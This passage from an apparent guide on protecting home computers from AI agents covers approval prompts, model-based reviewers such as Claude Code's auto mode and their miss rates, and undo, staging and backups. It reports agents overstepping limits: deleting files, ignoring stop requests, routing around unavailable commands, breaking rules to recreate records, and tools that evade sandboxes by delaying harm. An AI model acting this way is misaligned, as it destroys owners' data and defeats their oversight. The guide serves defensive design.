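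For repetitive jobs at home, the results support having the owner check the first batch. An agent archiving 1,940 newsletters could move 20, show them to the owner and then continue without further prompts. If it has misunderstood what counts as a newsletter, the owner has 20 messages to move back. The agent can still mishandle an unusual message later, so the remaining moves should also be reversible.

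### Making people look

Researchers have also tried to make prompts harder to ignore. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, tested warnings that change their appearance, using brain scans in one experiment and mouse movements in another. As in the five-day study described earlier, attention to the changing warnings faded more slowly than attention to unchanging ones. But while a new border or colour can attract attention, it doesn't help an owner who can't understand the command in the prompt.

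A stronger method is to make people interact with the important detail before they can continue. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, showed people a realistic but fake request to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". Of those who saw an ordinary dialog, 61% (53 of 87) agreed to install it, compared with 32% (31 of 96) of those who had to retype the publisher's name first. Retyping hardly affected installation when the publisher was the real Microsoft (60%, compared with 63% with the ordinary dialog).

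In another experiment, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed people the same dialog repeatedly before changing its message. When the text was highlighted in yellow and black, 15% noticed the change immediately, compared with 14% for the plain dialog. Among people who had to retype the text, 73% noticed. The same researchers replicated the experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* and found that two designs that forced people to interact with the text stayed just as effective as the repetitions increased.

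Retyping has drawbacks, though. It was the slowest of the designs in the installation experiment, and nearly a third of the people who retyped the misspelled name still installed the software. When a game asked for access to all files and folders, only 2 of 28 people who had to retype the request agreed, compared with 41 of 81 who saw the ordinary dialog. But retyping cut approval of a harmless request from 57% to 23%, so some people may have refused to avoid the effort. These groups were small. The repetition tests also lasted only a single session, so they don't show whether people would still pay attention after months of use.

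A harness could require retyping only for rare actions that would cause large, permanent losses. Before the agent deletes the photos, for example, the owner might have to type "640", the number of photos that exist only on that computer. Typing "delete" would be less useful because the word is the same every time, so people could learn to enter it without reading.

### When the owner is away

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced* explains that approval prompts can be sent to a chat app, so an owner can answer them from a phone. Clear descriptions matter even more there, because the screen is small and the owner may be out and distracted. A permanent grant can also be as easy as a single approval. In the chat app Matrix, a tick reaction allows a command once and an infinity sign allows it always, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. A safer design would offer only "once" and "deny" on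 the phone and allow lasting changes only on the computer.

Permission prompts can appear outside the chat with the agent. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for OpenClaw, lets the owner chat with the agent through Telegram but shows blocked network connections on a separate screen (NVIDIA, *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests*, 2026). This makes it harder to mistake the agent's text for a real permission prompt, but gives the owner a second place to check.

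If nobody answers the prompt, the harness should deny the action. OpenClaw's older documentation treats a timeout as a denial, and the newer version also denies by default when no approval screen is available. Denial can leave a job unfinished overnight, but approving by default would make the prompt useless when nobody is watching. The agent can continue with parts of the job that don't depend on the answer and save the request for the morning. The harness should check the facts again before showing the saved request, because the files or the price may have changed.

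The owner also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model reading a message. Summer Yue's typed instructions to stop had no effect, and she had to end the processes on the computer itself. A stop button should make the harness refuse further tool calls, end any commands still running and cancel scheduled jobs. Closing the chat window may do none of these. The button should also work from the owner's phone, through a separate control that the agent can't change.

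If the harness has no such button, an owner who is away from home can disconnect the computer through the router's app, provided the router has one. An agent whose model runs in a data centre then can't request new actions. The owner can also cancel the agent's access on the mail provider's website, which works even if the computer isn't responding. Neither step stops a script that is already deleting local files. It is best to test the stop procedure on a harmless job, such as copying a large folder, before giving the agent access to anything valuable.

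## Letting a model review actions in place of the user

If an agent requests permission while its owner is asleep, part of the job may have to wait until the owner answers. Alternatively, a second model can review the request and decide immediately. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced as a research preview for Team plan customers. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the consumer plans, Pro and Max, and on Team. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later. People who had already set a different mode keep it unless they agree to switch.

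### From request to verdict

Suppose an owner keeps a holiday website in a project folder and asks Claude Code to "get rid of the blurry photos". The originals are in the Pictures folder, outside the project.

1. Claude Code first applies the owner's own rules. A "never" rule blocks an action, an "ask" rule still produces a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule lets an action run without review.
2. The agent looks through the website's files and takes some pictures off the gallery page. Tools that can't change anything mostly pass without review, and so do most edits inside the project folder.
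3. The agent asks to run a shell command that deletes 60 originals from Pictures. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. The filter flags the deletion, so the same model considers it again, this time reasoning before it answers. Most flagged actions turn out to be harmless and run. This one would destroy files that existed before the session, and the owner may only have meant the website, so the reviewer should block it.
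5. The agent receives the refusal, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. It can leave the originals alone and finish the gallery page.
6. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the owner gets prompts again.

The owner can look up a blocked action afterwards and let the agent retry it. No mode automatically approves commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting the whole home folder, unless the owner has turned that protection off.

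### What counts as permission

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the text of the files and web pages the agent has opened. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It removed the text of files and web pages so that instructions planted there don't reach the reviewer. A separate scan checks whatever the agent reads for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

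Anthropic also tried a reviewer that saw everything, which did worse on real cases of overreach. Another, which saw only the tool calls, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Because the reviewer has so little information, it often can't check where a detail came from. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer would block this because the user never identified that job, which might have belonged to someone else.

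Anything the agent chose by itself is generally unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an instruction to act. According to Anthropic's documentation, to clear a block the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. For example, "delete the 60 blurry originals in Pictures" should lift a block on deleting those photos, but "you can delete files" would not.

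The reviewer should also enforce restrictions that the user states in the conversation. If the user writes "wait until I've checked the list", the reviewer should block the deletion until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it, as it may have removed Summer Yue's instruction to her agent. Compaction can't remove a "never" rule.

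### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published three tests in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test set | Actions | What counts as an error | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocking the action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach from employees' sessions | 52 | Allowing the action | 6.6% | 17% |
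| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowing the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

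This error matters at home, where requests such as "sort out my photos" are normal. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so a misunderstanding may go further before anyone notices. An owner can help by saying what to do with the files, for example "move the duplicates to a folder and delete nothing".

If two of 1,000 actions were dangerous, a reviewer with the March rates would wrongly block about four of the 998 harmless ones. It would catch 1.66 of the two dangerous ones on average, so about seven in ten blocks would be false alarms. If the reviewer's errors on the two dangerous actions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83², or 31%.

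The fast filter alone would reduce that chance to about 13%, but it would wrongly block 85 actions. At that rate, it would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and the prompts would return. The second check prevents nearly 400 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through, which is a sensible tradeoff if the owner has backups but a poor one if the agent is working on the only copy of a file.

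All of this depends on a 17% miss rate, or about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the chance of at least one miss in the example could be anywhere from 18% to 51%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since added rules and made Claude Sonnet 5 the default reviewer, so the current rate may be quite different.

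### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic later compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used either manual approval or auto mode. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

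These are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so the comparison could mislead if the systems flag the two modes at different rates. For example, if they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented figures), serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have given the agent different work from those in manual mode.

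Although other biases favour auto mode, its sessions probably contain more actions, and so more chances for something to go wrong. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that switching modes would cut an owner's risk by more than half.

### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026, but it considers only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox, such as using the network or changing a file outside it. Codex can work freely inside the sandbox.

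*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates model review with 10,000 agent actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex, the agent, found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users for all 720.

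The reviewer also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This rate can't be compared with Claude Code's lower one, because OpenAI invented its cases while Anthropic collected real ones. Both companies acknowledge that deliberate attacks sometimes get past their reviewers.

Codex's reviewer has access to more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer's inputs include tool outputs, and it can make read-only checks of its own. This lets it look up facts but also exposes it to text from strangers. The reviewer interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer considers it again and may still refuse.

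The sandbox greatly reduces the number of decisions that a model has to get right. But if the owner's photos are in a folder that Codex is allowed to change, Codex can delete them all without review.

### Outside tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode, and was designed to find the conditions in which it would do badly. Its test, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests about running software on servers. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open exactly what the agent should act on, how far it should go, or how risky the action is. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something.

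Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project. The rate was highest in cleanup jobs, at 92.9%. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state.

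Even among the 160 actions the reviewer saw, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The results fit Anthropic's finding that the reviewer goes wrong in judging consent. The test dates from April and concerns professional work, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to a home computer today, but owners have good reason to expect more errors when they give vague instructions.

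Some harm isn't visible in the command. For example, "make clean" runs whatever steps a project's build file lists under that name, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

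The researchers ran Claude Code's auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so the results are more a test of the design than of Anthropic's own models. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran in a simpler harness with no approval step. Telling the reviewer to be stricter wouldn't have solved this. When the researchers' own reviewer saw only the text, it stopped more of the harm but also blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks.

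The researchers' solution, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container without network access and gives the reviewer a short report of what happened. Caper keeps the changes the reviewer approves and reverses the rest. When it replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer, with the same two models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and only 2.0% of the harmless twins were blocked. A tool could still fool Caper by detecting the container and delaying its harmful actions, and nobody has tested Caper against an attacker who tries to fool it. Until consumer products work this way, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a downloaded script is safe.

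### Who should decide

Anthropic argues that a model reviewer should be compared with how people actually use permission prompts. In its own test, the reviewer stopped far more of the planted commands than the paid testers did, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on. Almost any reviewer is an improvement for users who had turned prompts off. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

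Michael and Roesner object that such reviewers are opaque and give users little control. Their clearest example is the email draft that the Claude chatbot created without asking, apparently because a model had approved it. They consider Codex less of a problem because its reviewer has a visible switch and was off by default when they tested it. But the switch covered every tool in the session, so users couldn't let the reviewer handle web requests while still making decisions about email themselves. They argue that a product should always tell users when a model is making the decision.

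Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses this. Michael and Roesner acknowledge that users can turn it off, and Anthropic's settings guide explains how to print the reviewer's rules and add new ones in ordinary sentences. Users can also keep auto mode on and write "ask" rules for the few actions they want to decide themselves.

But a model still interprets those sentences, so reading them doesn't tell the owner how the model will decide a particular case. The explanation for a block is usually just the name of a rule. Claude Code notifies the owner about blocked actions, but nothing marks an action that the reviewer wrongly approved. "Ask" rules for shell commands can also miss a command that the agent words differently.

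The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Anthropic's evidence is about how often bad actions run, while Michael and Roesner's is about whether users know who is deciding and can change it. An owner who has stopped reading permission prompts should turn the reviewer on, because they would give up little real control. They should still decide for themselves about payments, messages to other people and deleting files that have no other copy. This arrangement can still fail, since people in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the overreach that a model had flagged for them.

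### OpenClaw and local models

OpenClaw also has an auto mode, but the owner has to choose it. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains that commands on the owner's approved list run immediately and a reviewer assesses the rest. The reviewer can allow a low-risk command to run once. Risky or unclear commands go to the owner, as do any that the reviewer fails to assess in time. Claude Code normally sends a refusal back to the agent instead of asking the user, so OpenClaw's version is more cautious but will interrupt the owner more often.

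The reviewer receives the command, the folder it would run in, the names of any environment settings and an automatic analysis of the command's structure. It doesn't receive the user's request, so it can judge whether a command looks dangerous but has little basis for deciding whether the user asked for it. The reviewer covers only shell commands on the computer, so an email sent through a separate mail tool needs its own rule. OpenClaw's announcement includes no error rates.

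An owner who runs the agent on a local model can choose a different model as the reviewer. A stronger model from a company such as OpenAI will probably judge better, because Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising risk and the user's intent. But the company then receives each command the model reviews, along with any file names or private details in it. If the owner doesn't choose a reviewer, OpenClaw uses the agent's own model, which is likely to repeat some of its own mistakes.

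Codex's reviewer is partly open, since OpenAI publishes its code and rules and lets users edit the rules. It may not work with another company's model, though. *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found?*, a blog post by the software vendor Aident, describes reports of Codex failing to find its reviewer in such setups and recommends going back to manual approval.

Free safety models that run on a home computer are no substitute so far. Wu and colleagues tested two, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on their hidden-harm tasks. With gpt-oss-safeguard, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 15.7% of the harmless versions of those tasks. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing. On a broader set of 682 programming tasks, harm fell from 19.7% without a reviewer to 18.6% with gpt-oss-safeguard and 16.0% with Qwen3Guard.

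Better information may not make up for a weak model either. With Caper's reports, a weaker reviewer blocked 4.9% of harmless twins, down from 53.9%, but harm didn't fall (33.3% with the reports, 25.5% without). An owner who wants to run everything locally will get more protection from a sandbox that holds only copies of their files than from a small model that approves commands.

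## Undoing what the agent did

Some harmful actions get past every check, whether by a model or by the owner. How much the owner then loses depends on whether an intact earlier copy exists. Often there isn't one, and the loss was permanent in 40% of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### Undo instead of warnings

Interface designers were arguing for undo long before anyone ran an AI agent. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, observed that people who have seen the same confirmation question a few times click "OK" out of habit, even when they should click "Cancel" (Salon, 2000). In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), Platt called confirmation boxes "completely ineffective" and wanted to abolish them.

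Raskin's son Aza turned the argument into a rule in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (A List Apart, 2007). His model was Gmail, which deletes a message at once, shows a link to undo the deletion, and keeps the message in the trash in case the owner misses the link. Owners need an extra click only when they delete something by mistake.

He also rejected warnings that people can't click through, such as a game that makes players type a character's name before deleting it. He thought people concentrate on the typing and still don't think about the deletion. This judgment was too harsh, given how much retyping helped in later experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. But some people in those experiments retyped the suspicious name and installed the program anyway, and undo would have helped them.

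The argument suits agents well because an owner who can reverse a batch of file changes can look at the actual result, which is easier than predicting it from a command. It doesn't cover actions that nobody can reverse, and a piece that Salon (2000) published five days after the one on Raskin gives sending email as an example. The piece also estimates that offering undo for every action makes a program at least three times as complex. For files, the operating system can do much of that work by keeping the old contents whenever any program writes new ones.

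### Five ways back

A backup is a copy of files stored on another disk or online. Version history keeps earlier versions of each file, and a snapshot saves the state of a whole folder or disk. Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the owner accepts them. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund.

| Method | What it restores | Later work it discards | Can the agent destroy it? |
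|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Files as they were at the last backup | Changes since then to whatever the owner restores | Yes, if the drive is connected or the agent has the login |
| Version history | One file, to any saved version | Later changes to that file | Often, because it belongs to the same account as the file |
| Snapshot | A whole folder or disk at one moment | Everything anyone has changed since, if the owner restores all of it | Usually only with administrator rights |
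| Staging | Nothing, because the originals haven't changed | The agent's unaccepted work | Only if it can reach the real files another way |
| Compensation | Roughly the earlier position, such as the money but not the fees | None | It can use up the chance, for example by missing a refund deadline |

Most home computers already have at least one tool that can restore earlier versions of files. Time Machine, the backup program in macOS, copies changed files to another disk every hour by default. It keeps hourly copies for a day, daily copies for a month, and weekly copies until the disk is full. It also keeps snapshots on the Mac's own disk for about a day, which help when the backup disk isn't connected.

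File History in Windows saves changed files to an external or network drive every hour, but only from certain folders, such as Documents and Pictures, unless the owner adds others. The saved copies are ordinary files, so an agent running under the owner's account can delete them while the drive is connected.

Btrfs and ZFS, file systems used mainly on Linux and on home storage boxes, can take a snapshot almost instantly. A snapshot covers only the areas the owner has selected in advance, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an owner whose files are on another file system has to move them first. Snapshots are normally stored on the same disk as the originals, so they are lost if it fails.

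Cloud storage services typically keep deleted files for about 30 days, and most also keep older versions of changed ones. This helps when deleting a file on the computer also deletes the cloud copy. But an agent that controls a browser where the owner is signed in can empty the online trash too.

Git suits text and code better than photographs. Zhong and colleagues note that it does not track anything outside the project or any files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive or very large ones. Git stores its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, as reportedly happened when the 48,000 files were lost.

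Claude Code's own rewind feature has a larger gap because, as Anthropic warns, it doesn't track files changed by shell commands. It can reverse an edit the agent made with its built-in tool, but not a deletion with rm, the command shown in the screenshots of the wiped profile folder.

### One copy out of reach

An agent may delete backups on a connected drive because it used the wrong path, or because it was told to free up space and treated old backups as clutter. An attacker may also delete them on purpose. At least one copy therefore has to be stored where no command on the agent's computer can change it.

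In the simplest arrangement, the owner stops the agent, connects an external drive, makes the backup, and unplugs the drive, but people forget to do this. A second computer or storage box can instead fetch the files on a schedule, using a login that isn't stored on the agent's computer. Some online backup services also keep deleted files for a fixed period that the computer being backed up can't shorten.

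The protected copy also has to include versions from before the damage, because a backup program copies damaged files along with good ones. In 10% of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the user noticed the harm only later, and in another 8% the user never noticed, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key. Thirty days of cloud history is too short for someone who opens the family photographs twice a year. Time Machine's weekly copies will probably go back far enough if the disk has room for them.

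A backup that the owner has never restored from may not work. The owner can test it by restoring one photograph to a different folder, which takes a few minutes.

### Keeping what the owner did since

Suppose an agent rewrites a letter on Monday, and the owner adds a paragraph on Tuesday before noticing that the rewrite was wrong. Restoring Sunday's copy would remove both the agent's mistake and the owner's new paragraph.

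*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files that somebody had edited afterward. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the later work in all eight cases. Merging, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's changes, kept the later work in all eight. It also removed the agent's edit in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, so the program left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

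The same mistake can happen in Git. When another person had saved a version after the agent's, the usual command for undoing the latest version removed that person's version and left the agent's in place. These cases were constructed, so they don't show how often such losses happen, but an owner can easily avoid them by restoring the old file to a different folder and comparing it with the current one.

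A more ambitious solution dates from 2003. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server whose administrator could undo a mistake without losing the mail that had arrived since. If the administrator had set up a spam filter wrongly, recovery took three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The whole system returns to a state saved before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The administrator corrects the filter.
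3. **Replay.** The system repeats everything that has happened since, including incoming messages and users' own deletions, with the corrected filter in place.

Replay works because a program in front of the server records what each request was meant to do, such as "delete this message", rather than the resulting contents of the disk. The corrected filter can therefore treat the same message differently during replay.

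Undo can also contradict what people have already seen. A corrected filter may remove a message that somebody has already read, and the system then has to make up for the discrepancy. The same problem limits undo for agents, since restoring a calendar doesn't change the fact that a guest has seen the invitation.

### How well undo has worked

An undo command may not restore everything. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent programs. Of 128 reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and ten are unclear. Rolling back the agent's own changes worked fully in one of 15 reports.

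Some of the failures came from undo commands that worked as designed. A user of the programming agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost some of their own unsaved work. In another program, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

These numbers aren't failure rates, because 98 of the 128 cases rest only on GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks. Language models also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The reports are still a good reason to test the undo command before relying on it, using an unimportant folder that contains some of the owner's own edits.

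Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports. A log lets the owner see which files the agent touched and restore only those, although it can't restore them by itself.

### Changes that wait for the owner

Staging stores the agent's changes separately and leaves the real files untouched, so there is nothing to restore. YoloFS, an experimental file system, stages every change the agent makes and keeps a map of which version of each file the agent should see. The agent sees one ordinary-looking folder that combines the real files with its own changes.

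Take a folder that contains letter.txt, old-draft.txt and scan001.pdf. The agent makes one edit, one deletion and one rename:

| What the agent does | The real file | What YoloFS records | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits letter.txt | Keeps its old text | A copy in the store, which receives the edit | The new text |
| Deletes old-draft.txt | Still exists | "Absent" at that name | No such file |
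| Renames scan001.pdf to bill.pdf | Keeps its old name | The new name, pointing to the real scan | Only bill.pdf |

Renaming the scan doesn't copy any of its data, however large the file is. Older systems of this kind, such as OverlayFS on Linux, normally copy the whole file to rename it, which is slow for a folder of videos.

When the agent finishes, YoloFS shows the owner that one file was modified, one deleted and one renamed. These are net changes, so a temporary file that the agent created and then removed doesn't appear. The owner can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later, but the agent can't commit anything itself. If the owner commits, YoloFS puts the new letter in place, deletes the draft and renames the scan.

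Staging protects the original files only until the commit, so the owner still needs a backup. If changes stay staged for days and the owner edits an original file in the meantime, the commit could overwrite it with the agent's version and lose that edit.

People without YoloFS can get a rough version of this by giving the agent a copy of the folder and comparing it with the original afterwards. Copying takes space and time, but the method works on any computer as long as the agent can't access the original.

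### Letting the agent correct itself

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. Going back doesn't erase the abandoned attempt, so the owner can still see what went wrong.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source files it had just packed. In three tasks, the damage came from a compiled program whose code the agent couldn't read directly. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, and the researchers didn't tell it to look for damage.

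With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, but they stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of the job. In the other two, a command overwrote settings files, and the agent judged that the task required the new contents.

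Without YoloFS, Claude Code did not prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. Codex asked for permission each time, but its prompt showed the command and not the hidden effect.

The real files survived all 11 tasks with YoloFS, which is a strong result for staging. The eight self-corrections are weaker evidence for home use, because each project had at most 41 lines of code and a missing file was easy to spot. One missing photograph among thousands would be harder to notice. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how many would have rejected the three remaining changes.

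*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewinds the agent's conversation along with the files. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the system restores both to that point. The agent also writes a note about what failed, which it keeps after the rewind. On 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%.

Restoring the files mattered most. A version that rewound only the conversation succeeded in 43.9% of tasks, worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent had lost its record of changes that were still on the disk.

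These results measure finished jobs rather than prevented harm. After each submission, the agent also received feedback on the first requirement it had failed, which a home user's agent usually won't get. AgentRewind restores only the folder the agent is working in, so it can't reverse network requests, actions on outside services or changes elsewhere on the computer.

A rewind can also cause an outside action to happen twice. If the agent emails an invoice and is then rewound to a point before the email, its restored conversation no longer shows the email. Unless its note mentions the email, it may send another. A harness therefore needs a list of messages and payments that no rewind can erase, and should check the list before repeating one.

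Users also need a way to restore the agent's saved memories to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. Only 27 offered any rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback. An OpenClaw owner's backup should include the agent's memory files, because restoring damaged documents after a prompt injection isn't enough if the planted instruction is still in those files.

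### What no snapshot brings back

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must have the right to put it back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. Four common actions on a home computer fail at least one of these:

- **A secret the agent has read.** Restoring the file doesn't remove its contents from the conversation or from the model provider's servers.
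- **A sent message.** The recipient has a copy, and deleting the sender's copy changes nothing.
- **A payment.** The money is in someone else's account, and getting it back depends on the seller or the bank.
- **A deletion on a remote service.** The files were never on the home disk, so a snapshot of that disk doesn't contain them.

Compensation, which means offsetting an action with a later one, sometimes helps. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to the "saga" in database research, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action, so that a program can cancel the hotel if the flight booking fails. Hapuarachchi found three research systems that had tested this for agents' external actions, but no agent program in use that offered it, so the owner has to request the refund or write the apology.

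Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests show that an action's name is an unreliable guide to whether it can be undone. After someone closed a tab and reopened it, text typed in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox. In Safari, it came back only if the page itself had saved it. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy a half-written application form or do no harm. Sufi also reviewed, with AI help, the draft reversibility ratings for 148 agent tools and agreed with only 75. Of his other 73 ratings, 67 were more cautious than the draft.

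An undo button that reverses only part of what an agent did can mislead people. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that the undo screen preview what it will restore and mark every effect it can't reverse. After the invoice job, the screen could offer to restore the files and show that the email to the accountant will remain sent.

### Buying time before the point of no return

If an action can't be undone, the next best thing is to delay it or limit the harm it can do. The simplest way is to have the agent write drafts and the owner send them. Drafts don't suit a job that has to run overnight, but a delay may work. The harness can hold outgoing messages for an hour, then send them unless the owner objects.

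Gmail's "undo send" lasts at most 30 seconds, which is too short for someone who isn't watching, and it probably doesn't cover mail that an agent sends through another program. A reader of A List Apart's article objected that delays annoy people who use email for urgent business. The delay can be shorter for mail to people the owner writes to every day, since a mistaken message to them usually matters less.

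A pause can help even if only the agent rechecks its work. In one test in *EnvOS* (2026), researchers altered a value that an agent had entered in a clinic's booking system, and the agent noticed every time. It repaired the entry in all seven runs where it could still change its selection, but in none of the three where the alteration came at submission. In those three, it tried to delete and recreate the record, which the rules forbade, when it could have reported the problem. Ten runs of one scenario are weak evidence, but they suggest that agents should check their work before the final click and report any problems they find afterward.

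Trash folders let the owner reverse a remote deletion, as long as the agent can't empty them. Google offers a permission that lets a program move Gmail messages to the trash but not delete them permanently, and Gmail keeps them there for 30 days. With that permission, Summer Yue's agent could still have made a mess of her inbox, but she could have restored the messages. The permission also allows sending, so outgoing mail needs a separate control.

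For payments, a separate card with a low limit caps the loss. If the card holds $50, the agent can lose at most $50, whether it misreads the task or falls for a fake shop. The bank or card company has to enforce the cap, because the agent may be able to change a limit in its own settings. The cap fails if the card tops itself up from the owner's main account.

The owner of a revocable token can't undo its theft but can cancel it within a minute, which makes it worthless to the attacker. A leaked medical letter or photograph of a passport can't be cancelled this way, so the only real protection is to keep such files where the agent can't read them.

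### Whether anyone looks in time

Undo, like a permission prompt, offers little protection if the owner doesn't check what they are accepting. Reviewing a large batch of changes can be as tiring as answering prompts one by one. If an agent changes 800 photographs, checking each for two seconds takes almost 27 minutes, and most people will press "accept" long before the end.

A good summary leaves the owner much less to review. "790 photos renamed by date, nine moved, one deleted" takes a few seconds to read, and the owner can then open the one deleted file. The harness should list deletions first, along with any file that has shrunk sharply. Otherwise, a finished letter that the agent overwrote with placeholder text would look like any other modified file.

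Nobody seems to have tested how carefully people review staged changes over weeks of use. Owners will probably become habituated to these reviews too, since most batches will be fine. Unlike a prompt, a batch doesn't make the agent wait for the owner. Accepting a bad batch is also easier to reverse than approving a bad payment, provided the old files still exist. For a few months after the owner accepts the changes, a harness could keep every replaced or deleted file in a place where the agent can't write.

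## One home computer configured from start to finish

Suppose a hobbyist wants OpenClaw to sort files, draft emails and book travel on a single family laptop. The laptop holds photos and tax files, and its browser stays signed in to the main email account and the bank. With its standard settings, the agent could reach all of this from the first message, so the hobbyist needs to make several changes before connecting any accounts.

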